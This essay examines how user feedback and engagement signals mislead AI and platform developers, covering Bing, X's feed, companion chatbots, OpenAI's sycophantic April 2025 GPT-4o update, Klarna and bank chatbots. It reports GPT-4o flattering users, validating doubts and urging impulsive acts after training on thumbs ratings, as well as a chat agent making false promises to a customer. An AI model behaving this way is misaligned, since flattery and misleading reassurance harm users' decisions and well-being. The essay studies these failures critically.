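This reading fits the results for actions and value judgements fairly well. The classifier's scales for both measure how much the user delegates to Claude, so they can flag conversations that didn't harm the user. For example, a man who knows he gets cruel when he is angry may be wise to let Claude write the messages in his divorce. Users in flagged conversations mostly asked for scripts or verdicts, and rarely objected to the ones they got.

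Visible regret was uncommon, as we would expect if deferring to Claude was usually sensible. About 270 of the 1.5 million December conversations contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. The researchers summarised 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions, so at most about 2% of such conversations contained those signs. But the figure would also be low if most people who regretted the advice never told Claude.

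However, among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority over them or were strongly attached to it. Deferring may not have caused the harm, since people in crisis may be both more inclined to defer and more likely to make decisions they later regret.

A wish to defer to Claude can't explain why conversations involving distorted beliefs also had above-average ratings. Someone who defers to an expert wants the expert to be right, and gains nothing from a confident mistake. In most of these conversations, Claude was endorsing what the user already thought, so she wasn't deferring.

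Researchers could separate sensible delegation from harmful delegation by contacting a random sample of these users some weeks later. The man who let Claude write his divorce messages, for example, could say whether they had expressed what he meant and whether he would let Claude write such messages again.

### Reading the next message

Users who never press a feedback button may still show what they think in their next message. Shi and colleagues built the *WildFeedback* training examples from WildChat, an existing collection of ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4o check each message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. It found dissatisfaction in 27,711 of 628,467 messages and satisfaction in 8,186.

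Human experts labelled some of the messages too. GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, fairly well on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) and less well on dissatisfaction (0.50). OpenAI's classifier did worse, barely agreeing with annotators when it judged users' next messages. Part of the reason may be that Shi and colleagues looked for specific signs, such as thanks or a complaint that the assistant had ignored a request, while OpenAI asked for a general verdict.

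A complaint doesn't always mean the answer was bad. The signs of dissatisfaction include factual errors and missing detail, but also requests for revision and unrealistic expectations. If a user asks for next week's lottery numbers and complains when the assistant says it can't know them, the honest answer becomes the rejected example. Some users complain because the assistant has refused to produce something harmful. Shi and colleagues anticipated this and told the models that wrote the preferred answers to keep them safe, so they were already correcting users' feedback by their own standard.

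A model wrote each replacement answer from GPT-4o's summary of what the user seemed to want, such as shorter and more direct replies. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare 500 pairs of rejected and replacement answers. Without seeing the summary, it often preferred an answer written without regard to the user's wishes. With the summary as a checklist, it judged that more than 70% of GPT-4o's replacements served the user better, compared with about half of those by smaller models.

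A general judgement of quality can favour a different answer from the one a particular user wants. The user's wishes are the better guide on matters of taste, such as length or tone, but a worse guide when she is mistaken about a fact, because the summary will include her mistake.

Shi and colleagues report that models trained on this data did better on standard benchmarks and on their own checklist test. The checklists came from the same kind of feedback as the training data, so the test mainly shows that the models learned to give users what they had asked for. Liu, Zhang and Choi had less success with feedback from similar logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Using the content of users' feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved models' answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones. In their subtitle, they describe such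 feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy as a learning signal.

Noisy feedback is less of a problem when developers read it to find faults than when they train a model on it. A developer who reads 200 complaints about invented references can spot the problem even if 50 are unfair, but a model trained on all 200 will also learn from the unfair ones.

### When a fault looks like success

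Search engines faced a similar problem with behavioural signals years before chatbots did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and more of them clicked on advertisements because the results were worse.

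Bing wanted a larger share of all searches, so a rise in queries would normally have counted as progress. The total can be split into parts that mean different things:

Queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

More queries per session may mean people are struggling, whereas more sessions per user usually means they found the service worth coming back to. Suppose someone has five search sessions a month with two queries each, ten in all. If a fault raises that to 2.2 queries per session, her monthly total rises to 11. If she then loses patience and has only four sessions a month, the total falls to 8.8, but a short experiment will have ended before that happens. Kohavi and his colleagues therefore preferred sessions per user as the measure of success.

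An assistant's "turns per session" has the same weakness as queries per session. Sessions per user would be a better measure for a coding assistant, for example, although it still only counts visits. Sessions per user works for a search engine because people can go elsewhere and can usually tell whether they found what they wanted. It would work badly for an assistant that people returned to because they were lonely or because it kept telling them they were right.

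### What people engage with and what they say they want

Researchers can check behavioural signals more directly by asking people about the items a system chose for them based on their behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The platform ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes.

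Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them, hiding the page while it did so. The researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

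Twitter's own experiments had already shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Judged by time spent, the algorithm was giving people what they wanted, but Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

An earlier version of the article with the same title, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), reports other differences between ranked and chronological tweets, measured in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). GPT-4's judgements of the tweets' content differed in the same direction as the readers' judgements.

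The ranked tweets made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. A hedonist would need to know how these feelings added up and how long they lasted, but the survey asked only about the moment of reading.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked timeline, but may have included more tweets that agreed with the reader's own politics. Stated preferences can therefore also differ from the user's interest, at least if that interest includes having accurate beliefs or hearing from the other side. Nobody used this timeline, so the study can't show whether people would have liked it over time.

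Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that adding survey answers about individual posts to a ranking system can improve retention. If so, asking users what they want can help the company as well as the users, although survey answers are much scarcer than clicks.

### Different actions, different meanings

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how an algorithm that learns from people's behaviour can diverge from what they care about. The researchers studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts by 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and compared the labels with the values users said they held.

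Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, however, the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. How well people's behaviour matched their values depended on what they were doing:

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
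| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People often like or repost something because they agree with it, but a reply may be an argument. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every reply counted as 27 and everything else as 1, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. A person who keeps arguing with posts she hates could cause the system to show her more of them.

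Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this mechanism experimentally, and their evidence on behaviour comes from just 961 actions by 149 people. A second study confirmed the gap between the parties but found a slight positive match between Republicans' values and what the algorithm promoted. A mismatch in values also isn't necessarily bad for the user, since a pacifist, for example, may want to read about a war.

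Users in both parties overestimated how well X's algorithm matched their values. People know what they value, but they can't see which posts the algorithm left out. A survey asking users whether their feed reflected what mattered to them would therefore have overstated the match.

Both studies concern social media, where the system chooses among other people's posts, while an assistant writes its own replies. Engagement is still a mixed signal for assistants. If a user tells an assistant five times that it has misunderstood her, a company that counts messages will record her as highly engaged.

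### Companion chatbots and well-being

Heavy use is hardest to interpret for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. A study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 compared how people used these chatbots with how they felt about their lives. According to Stanford University (2026), some intense users did well, and people who were proud of their use or found it meaningful tended to report high well-being.

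People who used the chatbot intensely and had few friends and family around them tended to report low well-being, and the link was strongest among those who had come to it mainly for company. People who were more willing to tell it sensitive things also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in another person usually goes with feeling better. Two of the researchers, Zhang and Zhao, suspect the difference is partly because a chatbot can't confide in return.

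A company would probably count long sessions and personal disclosures as signs of a successful companion. According to these results, the same behaviour can come from a contented user or a lonely one, and an average across all users would not describe either group.

The correlation behind Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* can't establish that the chatbots do harm, though the title suggests they may. Unhappy people may have more to confide. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users have low well-being, and that 60% of them share sensitive information, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 46% of those who share will have low well-being, compared with 20% of those who don't, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. A bereavement could also make a person both lonelier and more talkative. The chatbot might even be helping people who would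 have felt worse without it.

Following the same people over time would show whether disclosure or unhappiness came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes separate research that suggests chatbots may add to users' loneliness. But even if disclosure came first, something else could have caused the unhappiness, such as a relationship that was slowly ending throughout.

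Randomised trials avoid this difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* cites two, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being from continued conversations with AI. Neither result rules out harm or benefit to a small group, such as isolated people who want company. A company that makes a companion chatbot could study this group by randomly varying how often the chatbot asks personal questions, or how readily it suggests calling a friend, and then asking users a few months later about their lives outside the app.

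## Company decisions made on satisfaction figures

Outsiders rarely see the figures a company uses when deciding to release a new version of an assistant. OpenAI described some of its own after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review and what the company thought had caused the problem.

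### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and the extra training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

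None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures rather than on their impressions.

OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

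Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on users and released one known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

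These details come largely from unnamed sources, but they fit OpenAI's account of good test results and uneasy staff. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

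Users liked the ChatGPT update in the A/B test, but many complained as soon as everyone had it. People in a test see one flattering reply at a time and may not know the model has changed. After the launch, they could compare replies with each other. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The people who complained may also not have been typical users, in which case the A/B test could have accurately measured what most users enjoyed.

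Users' complaints helped expose the fault within days, which is some evidence for trusting users. But users who believed the flattery had no reason to complain.

### How much OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI is sure of the order of events but less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

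Changes that look harmless separately could together make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a plain one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.4. With any one change, the plain reply still scores 0.6 points higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, so training favours it.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similarly firm conclusion from OpenAI's teams, who found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. To establish that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without that reward and compare how sycophantic the two versions were. Its published explanation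 describes no such comparison, so the reward is a likely but unproven cause.

Going back to the earlier version didn't solve the whole problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a version from late March to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said were too sycophantic.

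The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for many of these cases. Case reports also can't establish how far any version of ChatGPT caused a crisis.

### New rules for launches

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results were good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had said OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its tests overrule the "vibe checks". The new rule addresses that mistake, but it gives a few employees more power to act on their own taste, and they might block a model whose warm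 manner is good for users.

The company also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and comment before its launch, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term ratings give users time to see results, but users who are still pleased with a false belief will keep giving high ratings.

In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. The company also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. According to the newspaper, HH had made users more likely to return daily, so this measure would have favoured it.

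Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Whether ChatGPT became less sycophantic

By OpenAI's own figures, sycophancy fell sharply with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

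OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the reward and the tests relied on similar judgements, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what the grader penalised. A check by outsiders is therefore more informative.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran such a check in autumn 2025 and reported it in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. Half the conversations used ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, and half used the API, the connection for software developers. Two research assistants scored each reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

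In the chat interface, GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was three times GPT-5's. GPT-5 was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back, and its sycophancy score was nearly 1 per turn. The assistants scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, so this score could mean a mild compliment in almost every reply or a strong one in about every third reply.

The study is small, with only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two assistants' scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the separate behaviours). But the difference between the models persisted with either assistant's scores and with a language model's.

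Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October API results with an August run of the same scenarios. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October the balance had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a change to GPT-5 is a more likely explanation than a difference in testing methods. A sycophancy score from launch day may therefore not describe the model people use two months later.

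OpenAI says its 3 October 2025 update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, cut replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes one of the company's research leads saying in May 2026 that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant was less sycophantic.

Progress is less obvious across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, with no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. This is consistent with the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because the trend covers many companies' models and an assistant can stop praising users extravagantly while still arguing their side.

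Reducing sycophancy can also make a model's replies colder or more paternalistic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in conversations with simulated users. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. When the researchers instructed them to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell but cold or paternalistic replies became more common. In 110 conversations meant to detect such replies, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 25.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A company that replaced a reward based on thumbs ratings with a penalty for sycophancy would need to measure both faults.

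These tests measure how assistants behave. They are good evidence that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but they don't establish that GPT-5's users made better decisions or had better lives.

### Klarna's satisfaction parity

Customer-service departments use satisfaction scores to decide how much work to give software. In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents on customer satisfaction (Klarna, 2024).

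The company also reported that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished their errands in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected profit to improve by $40 million that year. OpenAI published the same figures on its website as an example of what its products could do.

Equal satisfaction is evidence of equal service only if software and staff deal with similar requests. These invented figures show how an assistant could match human agents overall while doing worse on every kind of request:

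| Who answers | Satisfied, simple requests | Satisfied, difficult requests | Share of requests that are simple | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 80% | 50% | 90% | 77% |
| Human agents | 90% | 70% | 35% | 77% |

Klarna could have avoided this problem by assigning incoming chats to software or staff at random and comparing the results. The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence than the satisfaction score, because customers with unsolved problems often come back. But some give up instead, and a month of data is too short to include a dispute that resurfaces when the next bill arrives.

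In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview.

The change was smaller than it sounds. Klarna had started a pilot with two remote agents, and it eventually aimed to replace the few thousand human agents it already hired through other companies. Fortune (2025) reports that, apart from hiring these freelance agents, Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) describes how Siemiatkowski soon clarified his comments. The company kept its AI assistant.

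Siemiatkowski gave no new satisfaction figure in the interview, so his remarks don't disprove the 2024 claim. He also didn't say whether the lower quality came from the assistant's answers, the outsourced agents' work or the difficulty of reaching anyone. The average customer may have been as satisfied with the software as with a person, while customers with unusual problems got much worse service. Klarna's experience is a reason to report satisfaction separately for difficult requests, but it doesn't show that AI service failed.

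### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia relied on call volumes rather than satisfaction figures. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of these with an AI voice bot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said that the bot, which sorted incoming calls, had reduced them by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

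Staff reported the opposite. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, so its account needs some caution. But the bank later conceded that workloads had increased, according to an Australian Financial Review report summarised in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

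On 21 August, CBA reversed the 45 job cuts and let staff choose to stay, move to another role or leave voluntarily. The bank admitted that its first assessment had not properly accounted for all the relevant business considerations (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

The bank's figure could have been accurate and still a poor basis for the decision. If demand grew by 3,000 calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would have 1,000 more calls to answer, even though the bot was saving work. A bot can also add to demand itself when it fails to solve customers' problems and they call again.

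Even without growth, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week seems too small to replace 45 full-time people, unless those calls were very long or the bot saved other work too. It comes to about 44 calls a week per job, or nine per working day.

The Commonwealth Bank's experience shows why companies should check how many calls still reach people before using containment to plan staffing. Employees noticed the problem from their own workload, as OpenAI's testers had noticed a problem from talking to the model. The public accounts cover staffing but not whether the bot gave customers good service.

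### Complaints about bank chatbots

Customers' complaints provide some of that missing evidence for American banks. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, estimates that 37% of the American population used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It draws on complaints from people who got stuck in what it calls "doom loops", where the chatbot repeated unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person.

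One customer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due. The virtual assistant kept returning the customer to the same steps, and the customer expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another person received a demand to pay a debt they said they didn't owe. The chatbot kept telling them to log in, but they had no account with the company.

If neither chat reached a human, both would count as contained, and neither customer may have stayed long enough to see a satisfaction survey.

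A chat agent told a third customer that the bank would open a dispute and provide a temporary credit within 48 hours. A week later the customer discovered that no dispute existed, and a second agent made the same promise. It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were people or software. If the customer ended the first conversation with a satisfied "thank you", it would have earned a good rating even though the bank didn't keep the promise.

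Many of the bureau's examples date from 2020 to 2022, when bank chatbots mostly followed fixed rules. A modern language model might have interpreted these requests correctly, but it would still need the authority to take a payment or open a dispute. PBS reports that older people and those whose first language isn't English may be especially likely to get stuck, so a bank would need to check results for these groups separately.

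Complaints can't show how often chatbots fail, because the regulator hears mainly from people who have a grievance and know where to send it. News coverage also overrepresents failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new assistants fail badly, and journalists report half of the failures but only 1% of the successes. Their coverage will include ten failures and about ten successes, so failures will make up half of the coverage but only 2% of the launches. Companies' announcements overrepresent successes, since firms like to publicise results such as Klarna's first month.

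For the same reason, the cases at OpenAI, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank can't show how often such decisions fail. OpenAI's is the most useful of the three because it documents how a harmful version passed review, which is worth knowing however common such failures are. The field study of support workers and the A/B tests of customer-service agents are better guides to typical results, although each covers only one company.

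A bank could estimate its own failure rate by randomly sampling contained chats and asking those customers a week later whether their problem was solved. It may have little financial reason to do so. The bureau cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction. If one chat in 43 caused a $30 late fee, customers would lose about as much as the bank saved, and the bank would also collect the fees.

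Competition may not correct this. The bureau points out that people discover how good a bank's customer service is only after they have chosen the bank, and that borrowers usually can't choose the company that administers their mortgage. A customer the chatbot failed to help may stay for years because leaving is difficult or impossible, and the company will count her as loyal in its retention figures.
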